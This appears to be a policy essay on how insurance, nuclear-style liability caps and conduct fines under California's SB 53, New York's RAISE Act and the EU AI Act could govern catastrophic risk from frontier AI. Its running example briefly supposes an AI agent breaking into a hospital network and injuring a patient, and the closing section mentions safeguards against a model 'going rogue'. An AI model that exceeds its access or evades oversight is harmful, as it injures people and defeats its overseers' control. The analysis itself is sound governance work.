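Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set prices. They also prefer independent risks, whereas a single AI error can cause many losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. A flaw in a widely used model could affect customers in every industry at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses criteria for insurability that include a limit on the maximum loss and an affordable premium, and an AI catastrophe could easily fail both.

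Competition can also push prices too low. According to Trout, insurers entering a new market often sell limited cover cheaply to win customers and gather data on losses. They can learn from small, frequent accidents, but a single catastrophe could ruin them first. AI poses some dangers that insurers know about and some that they have not considered. In Trout's review of past cases, insurers priced the first kind reasonably well, including nuclear accidents and the effect of pandemics on life insurance. They did badly with the second kind, such as terrorism before September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

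Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are riskier. They expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the sectors it serves. Trout replies that even crude prices could discourage developers from deploying too widely. In the running example, a developer that could earn $40 million a year in a new market would stay out if entering added $50 million to its premium, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safeguards. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack a particular protection, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. This encourages developers to adopt known precautions but gives them little reason to look for new ones.

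### What insurers cover in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The definition includes systems that produce code or other responses, so it could well apply to the agent that broke into the hospital's network. If the delivery company's policy had this exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the patient's injury. The company could then keep its promise to reimburse the developer only as far as its own funds allowed.

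The other two exclusions are narrower. One applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy for products and completed work. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen a growing number of insurers file with state regulators to use the three forms. But in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

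Trout thinks existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for a single incident. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company said its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that losses could be beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports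 that insurance had not fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but this warning is consistent with the other evidence.

Estimates of how much private insurers could cover are rough. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, and Trout puts the limit for one company at no more than $20 billion. The $10 billion harm in the running example is therefore close to these limits. The $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's clinical trial is far beyond them, since it would use up almost all of the roughly $1.1 trillion surplus of US property and casualty insurers.

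### What a useful insurance requirement would look like

A law that simply told AI companies to buy insurance might achieve very little. Trout compares a weak requirement with a stronger one.

| | Weak requirement | Stronger requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly routine | Specific catastrophes |
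| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure |
| Who can provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Only highly rated insurers that the developer does not own |

In the running example, $100 million of cover would add only $500,000 a year to the safeguard's value. The rule on ownership matters because many large companies have a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and a captive would have little reason to question its parent's optimism about a new model.

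Insurers willing to sell this cover are hard to find. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at yearly premiums of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail well above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, although its expected cost in the running example is $20 million. A price that high would reflect the insurer's uncertainty more than the developer's conduct.

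Trout would therefore encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk in a pool. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a financial reason to watch each other, because one company's disaster would cost them all money. They also know far more about frontier models than an outside insurer does.

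However, a mutual would be owned by the companies whose safety it judges. Trout points out that under negligence, an insurer with a monopoly could reduce claims by keeping industry standards low, since courts often compare a company's conduct with that of its competitors. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because the mutual would pay for the harm whatever the standard was. An insurance requirement therefore can't replace reform of the liability rules. If victims can't win in court, the insurer has little to pay for and little reason to demand precautions.

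### The government as insurer of last resort

Governments often end up paying for disasters that private insurers won't cover. Trout proposes that the US government charge AI developers for that protection in advance. Developers training models above a set level of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. In the running example, a fee that matched the uncollectable risk would be $80 million a year without the safeguard and $40 million with it. The fee would create the same incentive as near-miss damages, but it wouldn't require an accident or a lawsuit.

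To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely they are. Trout proposes paying respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will answer. People earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to choose "above 1%" and 30% do, those who chose it get the bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to do the same.

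Developers would still gain from understating the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that independent experts far outnumber developers, and heavily fining collusion. These measures might stop developers from biasing the survey, but they can't make up for what nobody knows about the risk. If the experts estimated the risk at a tenth of its true level, the safeguard would lower the fee by only $4 million a year. Even with the $10 million saved in ordinary damages, the developer would save less than the safeguard costs.

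The fee also has to depend on what each developer does. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear operators because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. His own proposal has a similar weakness if the fee depends mainly on computing power, since a careful developer and a careless one could pay the same amount for models of the same size. Weil made a related objection to AI taxes in the interview with Filan, saying that every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage but two equally large models can carry very different risks. Setting a separate fee for each developer would answer this objection, but someone would have to assess each developer's precautions before anything had gone wrong.

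Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers, using a formula called quadratic financing. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, while a project with one $4 million backer would receive only $4 million. This favours research that several developers find useful, but developers could abuse the formula by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

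The programme could not insure against the very worst outcomes, because no government could compensate anyone for extinction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For the very worst outcomes, the fee would work as a tax on risk. It could still change what a developer does, because the developer would pay it before any catastrophe.

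A less ambitious plan would have private insurers cover the first layers of loss and the government cover the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends such a scheme, modelled partly on the one for nuclear power, and suggests that the government could require security measures, transparency and premium contributions in return. Without those conditions, government cover would give developers no more reason to prevent the largest losses than they have now. Weil opposes using the nuclear scheme as a model because it caps what operators owe and leaves the public to bear the rest. He thinks a cap is tolerable when regulators know how to make a technology safe, but that nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe.

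## Nuclear power: capped liability and pooled insurance

The nuclear scheme that Weil rejects as a model dates from 1957. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against a meltdown, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act limits what the industry owes after an accident and makes every reactor owner help pay for accidents at other owners' plants. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

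### Who pays after an accident

The owner of each US reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), provides all of this cover. In 2025 the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million. ANI's *Insurance* explains that the $500 million has to last for the life of the site.

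If an accident does more damage than that, all the owners split the excess equally per reactor through "retrospective premiums", which they pay only after the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the limits, based on 95 participating reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | ANI | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
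| Retrospective premiums | Every reactor owner | $158 million per reactor | $15.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge | Every reactor owner | $7.9 million per reactor | $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. This protects them from a sudden bill, but collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, so victims could have to wait for compensation.

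No accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The scheme therefore worked well for one moderate accident but hasn't yet had to cover a catastrophe.

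The second layer also leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts. A planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors would need a single policy of at most $74 million, even though the whole plant could generate 462 megawatts. Laws that define a frontier model by its computing power could create similar gaps if several smaller models together posed a large risk.

### One company to sue

The Act makes the reactor's owner assume all liability for harm to the public, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most legal defences. If a faulty valve caused the accident, victims wouldn't have to find out who made the valve or prove that anyone was careless. A similar rule for AI would spare the injured hospital patient from working out whether the developer or the delivery company was at fault.

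Channelling also means that suppliers, such as valve makers, no longer fear being sued. A reactor owner can compensate by inspecting what it buys, since it has fairly few suppliers. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to supervise millions of customers, some of whom give AI agents access to systems the agents shouldn't use.

Investors care about who is liable. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a reposted Financial Times article, reports that Japanese concerns about liability held up a project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. US officials had assured Japan's lenders that they wouldn't have to pay for a meltdown, but nobody had put the promise in legal terms.

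### What the cap is worth

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. AIER's free-market proposal, *Nuclear Power* (2026), would repeal the Act and leave safety and insurance to private companies. Supporters say the Act gives victims a more certain source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

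The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a terrible accident is, and estimates have differed widely. Trout describes a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to infer how much risk they saw. The insurers seemed to expect serious reactor core damage about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

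Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten of these accidents did $50 billion of damage to the public. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, leaving $33.7 billion above the cap. On the insurers' estimate, the cap would then be worth about $8.4 million a year for each reactor, nearly eight times the average premium for a one-reactor site. On the government's estimate, it would be worth about $170,000. Neither estimate describes today's reactors, but the gap between them shows how heavily the size of the subsidy depends on the assumed accident rate.

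Removing the cap wouldn't make owners able to pay. Japan doesn't cap nuclear operators' liability, but after three reactors released radiation in the 2011 Fukushima disaster, damages to the public exceeded $90 billion and the government had to provide financial support. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar US accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

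The government backstops the industry in both countries, but owners stand to lose different amounts before it steps in. An owner with unlimited liability can lose the whole company. A US owner with one reactor would pay at most about $166 million in retrospective premiums for a meltdown at its own plant, the same as a one-reactor owner across the country would pay. Within the second layer, it pays roughly one cent of each extra dollar of harm.

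Nuclear plant owners do buy expensive safeguards, but liability is probably not the main reason. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, describes a company that spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator for a plant with two reactors. Even at today's rates, that company would risk only $332 million in retrospective premiums. To pay for itself through avoided premiums alone, the generator would have to cut the chance of a major accident by 30 percentage points. Fear of losing the plant and pressure from the regulator are better explanations.

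### Why operators watch each other

If an owner bears one cent of each dollar, the other owners bear 99 cents, so they have a reason to make that owner careful. Suppose five frontier developers, all able to pay, had to split the cost of any catastrophe equally. In the running example, the careless developer's share would be $2 billion, so it would skip the $20 million safeguard, as would a developer with only $2 billion to lose. But the safeguard would save the other four a combined $40 million a year, so they would gain by pressing the developer to buy it, or even by paying for it themselves.

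With 95 members, each would save only about $500,000 a year. That is too little to justify hiring its own inspectors, and each would prefer that others do the work. A large pool therefore needs a shared organisation to police its members.

Congress added retrospective premiums in 1975, but Trout notes that nuclear plant owners didn't set up effective self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. By then they had seen that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout takes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, because one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

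The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, inspects plants, grades their operators and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance gives it more power over operators. The NRC requires every site to have $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the plant itself after an accident. Only one company currently sells this insurance, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL insures only INPO members, so in practice a company has to accept inspection by the rest of the industry to run a reactor. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

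INPO can also escalate when a utility ignores its warnings. In one case, INPO took its warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

ANI also inspects plants and adds surcharges for weaker ones. Its ratings broadly agree with NRC reports and INPO's own safety index, so these insurers can apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. But ANI was already insuring plants before Three Mile Island, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers when companies depend on each other's conduct. That is plausible, but the NRC became stricter and the public more hostile at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the later improvement came from the mutual.

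Owners who share a reputation may also help each other hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the lawsuit began to reveal embarrassing facts about both. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did. An industry body for AI would face the same temptation, so it would need a duty to report serious findings to a regulator.

### The power to close a plant

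The NRC decides who may operate a reactor and stations inspectors permanently at the plants. It can issue violation notices, impose fines and order a plant to suspend operations. In 1987 it used an immediately effective order to close the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody outside the plant had been hurt.

Closing a nuclear plant is expensive because the plant is cheap to run once built. *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013) reports that running a nuclear plant cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. If the fossil-fuel cost sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is idle. A year's closure would cost about $165 million, almost exactly the owner's maximum share of the damages from a catastrophe,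 and the owner can lose that money even if no catastrophe happens.

Some evidence suggests that careful licensing also helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that had longer reviews before getting an operating licence went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show which part of a long review makes a plant safer. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed making its licensing and safety rules more flexible, so the system that produced these results may soon change.

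The government relies even more on penalties at its own nuclear sites. The Department of Energy covers all the liability of the contractors that run them, so damages give the contractors no reason to be careful. Instead, the department can fine them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break safety rules can face criminal charges.

### Did profit-seeking owners take less care?

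From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves. Some people feared that these companies would cut corners to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved. The study compared changes at reactors that changed hands with changes at those that didn't, a method that removes trends affecting the whole industry. Before the transfers, the two groups had similar safety records. The 2013 version, which covers 103 reactors, gives these estimates:

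| Safety measure | Change after transfer | Change at a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

The second column matters because the new owners ran their reactors for more of the year, which left more time for something to go wrong. The estimates in the first column are imprecise because these events are rare, so they are better evidence that safety didn't get much worse than that it improved by a particular amount. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods and found much smaller effects. The fall in unplanned shutdowns was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, but the finding that unplanned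 shutdowns fell now looks fragile.

Any improvement probably occurs because a badly maintained reactor stops producing electricity, and its owner loses revenue. Hausman (2014) stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that stringent rules are still necessary because owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. An owner about to retire a plant might skip repairs because it has little future profit to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study has to assume that this risk falls when small failures become less frequent.

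That assumption seems less reliable for AI. A fire usually interrupts a reactor's output, so preventing accidents often protects profit too. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen still answers other customers' questions well, and its developer loses no revenue until somebody discovers the problem and forces the developer to act.

### From reactors to AI models

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear scheme to frontier AI developers. They alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to pool their funds, as they did for nuclear power, and then to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Because the insurers wouldn't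 be competing with each other, they could share the cost of this work.

Trout argues that a liability cap well above a developer's wealth, backed by insurance, can put more money at stake than unlimited liability does. The developer with $2 billion in the running example would take the whole harm into account under a $10 billion cap with full insurance, provided the premium reflected its safeguards. The approach doesn't work for a company worth more than the cap, because that company would owe less than under unlimited liability.

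Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to deploy less without taking more care. But deploying less can be the right response to a very large risk, which is a reason to combine any cap with something like Trout's government fee.

Trout made this proposal when he still saw developers' inability to pay as the main problem. He now doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If he is right, INPO and NEIL are more useful precedents than the liability cap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, could grow into something similar, but Trout thinks it is still very far from that.

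INPO had an easier job than an AI equivalent would. When it began, most of its members were utilities with local monopolies, and all sold the same product. A company that taught another how to maintain a pump lost no customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and inspectors from one would see a rival's most valuable secrets. Competition law could also make it risky for developers to agree on limits.

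Reactors are also easier to understand than AI systems. US reactors are of two basic types, and engineers know how a core overheats and what cools it, so a regulator can require a particular number of emergency generators. Even so, two estimates of the accident rate differed by a factor of 50. *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear than those of nuclear accidents.

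A nuclear reactor stays in one place, and an inspector can check that it has shut down. If someone has stolen or published an AI model's weights, closing the developer's data centre does not stop people from running other copies. This limits what emergency powers over AI models could achieve.

Finally, the damage from a meltdown has a geographical limit. Fukushima was very expensive, but most of the world's reactors could have kept earning money. The US pool depends on this because the owners of the 94 other reactors must still be able to pay. An engineered pathogen could spread to every country where AI developers have customers, and there are only a few frontier developers to share the cost. If five developers split a $1 trillion harm equally, each would owe $200 billion at a time when investors and customers might be leaving all of them.

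## Fines for breaking safety duties when no one has been hurt

A trillion-dollar disaster might bankrupt five frontier developers even if they shared the liability, but any of them could pay a $50 million fine. A fine for careless conduct doesn't have to match the harm, and authorities can seek one before any harm occurs. California, New York and the European Union all include such fines in their frontier AI laws.

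### How large a conduct fine has to be

Before a developer pays a fine, lawmakers have to define a duty, officials have to discover that the developer broke it, the authority has to prove the breach, and someone has to set the penalty. In the running example, the duty could be to keep a team monitoring the model's use around the clock. To prove a breach, the authority would need staff records showing that nobody was on shift.

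A weak step in enforcement makes all the other steps less effective. If a developer lacks a required team, and officials notice this in two years out of five and win half the cases they bring, the developer has a 20% chance of paying a fine in any year.

The developer in the example has $2 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the $20 million safeguard saves it $10 million a year in expected damages, which leaves a shortfall of $10 million. If the fine is F and the yearly chance of paying it is q, the developer buys the safeguard when

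qF ≥ $20 million − $10 million.

If the developer has a 20% chance of paying the fine, F, then F must be at least $50 million. This minimum depends heavily on that chance and on whether the developer takes the threat of damages seriously.

| Yearly chance of paying the fine | Smallest sufficient fine if the developer expects to pay damages | Smallest sufficient fine if it ignores damages |
|---|---|---|
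| 100% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $400 million |

The last column may be more realistic. An optimistic developer, or a chief executive who expects to leave in a few years, will give little weight to a lawsuit after a catastrophe. A cautious lawmaker would therefore choose a figure closer to $100 million than to $50 million.

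A fine can also be too large for a small company to pay. Complying would save a start-up with $50 million only $250,000 a year in expected damages, so with a 20% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be almost $99 million to make complying worthwhile. Regulators can address this by hiring more inspectors to raise that chance. Doubling it to 40% would bring the necessary fine just below $50 million, which the start-up could pay.

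An unnecessarily large fine does little harm if the duty is clear and sensible, because the developer can avoid it by complying. The danger is that a large fine also makes developers comply with a bad duty. If officials required the wasteful second safeguard from the running example, the developer would buy it to avoid a $100 million fine.

### What California and New York can fine

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments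 and of the steps it took to follow the plan. It must also send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to produce a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or doesn't follow its plan. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

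In the running example, a 20% chance of a $1 million fine adds $200,000 a year to the safeguard's value, or 2% of the shortfall. Even if detection were certain, the fine would cover only a tenth of the shortfall. The total fine could be higher if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 leaves open how to count them, so a developer that went without its promised monitoring team for a year might have committed one violation or 365.

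The final amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to this low figure, according to the California Assembly analysis. The higher maximum wouldn't have been enough either, since a 20% chance each year of paying $10 million is an expected cost of only $2 million a year.

Detection also looks weak. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, and couldn't take on the work without extra money. The staff would have to review reports, investigate and bring cases. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, whereas a nuclear plant has a government inspector on site. The staff would therefore depend largely on published documents and on tips from employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, and from outsiders.

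The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains most of the same duties, but requires the safety plan to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but victims can't sue under the act.

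New York adds a registration system. A large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office can itself fine a developer $1,000 for each day that a filing is missing or remains false. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a frontier developer. The office's power to write rules may matter more, because it lets the office require further reports and publications without new legislation.

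The bill that New York's legislature first passed was much tougher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has neither those maximums nor the ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

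### Fines that grow with the company

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

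The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, it must wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land.

The European Commission also has better tools for finding a breach than California has. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and source code, up to the level that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. A provider that refuses access risks a separate fine. The Commission must still give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough skilled staff to use these powers.

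California nearly adopted a different kind of variable fine in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take safety precautions before training and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Fines for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, these limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

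The following table compares the maximum fines for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces them | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, make no false statements | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | New York attorney general, with a state office for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 0.01%, then 0.03% |
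| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, cooperate with investigators | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take precautions before training, release no unreasonably dangerous model | California attorney general | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | 1%, then 3%, if compute cost $1 billion |

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in about 53 minutes. Even for the smallest developers the law counts as large, with revenue just over $500 million, that is only about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine exceeds the $50 million needed in the running example once a company's revenue passes about $1.7 billion.

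How large a fine needs to be depends on what the safeguard costs and how often officials catch a breach. Revenue can be a useful stand-in for that cost. A monitoring team that costs $20 million for one developer might cost $200 million for another with ten times as many users. A fixed fine just large enough for the first company would be far too small for the second, while a fine set as a percentage of revenue would rise with the company's size.

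A fine based on a percentage of revenue works badly for a company that earns little but runs a dangerous model, perhaps only internally. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million limits this problem. SB 1047 would have handled it better by basing the fine on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, since training a frontier model takes a lot of it. However, computing power gets cheaper over time, so a model trained later would carry a smaller fine than an equally dangerous one trained earlier.

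### Days, repeat offences and lies

A fine per violation encourages arguments about what counts as one violation, and a daily fine avoids some of them. In the running example, a fine of $137,000 a day adds up to the necessary $50 million over a full year. But the authority must count from the first day of the breach. If the count starts only when an inspector complains, the developer can wait until it is caught, hire the team the next day and pay almost nothing.

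The RAISE Act's higher fine for repeat violations also has less effect than it may seem. With a 20% chance of being fined each year, a developer goes five years on average before its first fine, and only faces the higher rate after that. Frontier developers replace their models many times in five years. Escalation makes most sense for a company that has already shown that a small fine won't change its behaviour.

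Fines for false statements need to be especially large. Suppose a developer has broken a rule that carries a $50 million fine. If it admits this, it pays $50 million. If it lies, it has a 20% chance of being caught and paying that fine plus a second one for the lie. Lying is cheaper on average unless the second fine is more than $200 million. Under SB 53, each fine is at most $1 million, so admitting one breach costs up to $1 million, while lying about it, with the same 20% chance of being caught, costs up to $400,000 on average. A developer can't easily stay silent instead, because it has to publish what it did to follow its plan.

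SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This protects developers who make honest mistakes about a poorly understood technology, but it also invites legal disputes over which statements qualify. Anthropic (2026), a policy proposal from the AI developer, would go further than SB 53 by requiring companies to certify each year that they had followed their safety plans, with penalties for material misrepresentation. It also calls for fines that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, since it gains if its rivals have to pay for precautions that it already takes.

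### Penalties for the people in charge

The chief executive in the earlier example, who receives 1% of profits, gains $200,000 a year by skipping the safeguard. A 20% chance of a $50 million fine on the company reduces the expected gain to $100,000, which is still a reason to skip the safeguard if the executive expects to be gone before any catastrophe. A personal fine of slightly more than $500,000, with the same 20% chance of having to pay, would remove that reason.

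Personal penalties can therefore be small compared with company fines. They also fail easily, because the company may reimburse the executive unless the law forbids it, or give the responsible job to someone junior who can't stop a release. Anthropic's proposal would require each safety plan to name the corporate officer mainly accountable for it. That would make it harder for senior managers to say that somebody else was in charge, though the proposal attaches no personal penalty to the role.

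SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no criminal offences, and the EU's Article 101 only allows fines on the companies that supply the models. Prison can deter an executive who couldn't pay a large fine, or whose company would quietly cover it. But nobody can yet define "adequate" testing precisely enough to send people to prison over it. Criminal penalties seem better suited to executives who knowingly lie to a regulator.

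State officials can also pursue individuals under older laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The suit is based partly on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms the public. If it succeeds, it could worry executives much more than a $1 million fine on their company.

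### When a company writes its own rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but leave them the hardest part, which is choosing the tests, danger levels and safeguards. This keeps the rules from going out of date with every new model.

A fine for breaking a published safety plan punishes a developer that promises a precaution and fails to provide it, while a rival that never promised it owes nothing. Suppose one company's plan commits it to monitoring its model around the clock, and another's says it will monitor "as appropriate". If both companies leave the night shift empty, only the first has clearly broken its plan. A developer can also withdraw a promise that has become expensive, though SB 53 requires it to publish the changed plan and a justification within 30 days.

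Higher fines make this worse. A developer has little financial reason to rewrite its plan when the fine is $1 million per violation, but at $50 million its lawyers would probably remove every specific commitment they could. The law lists topics that the plan has to address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, which would weaken any argument by the attorney general that an empty plan isn't a "compliant document".

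A dispute early in 2026 showed how much the wording of a safety plan matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety plan required special protections against a model going rogue if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level, but the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the protections in place. OpenAI, which had written the plan, replied that the group had misread it. The company also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

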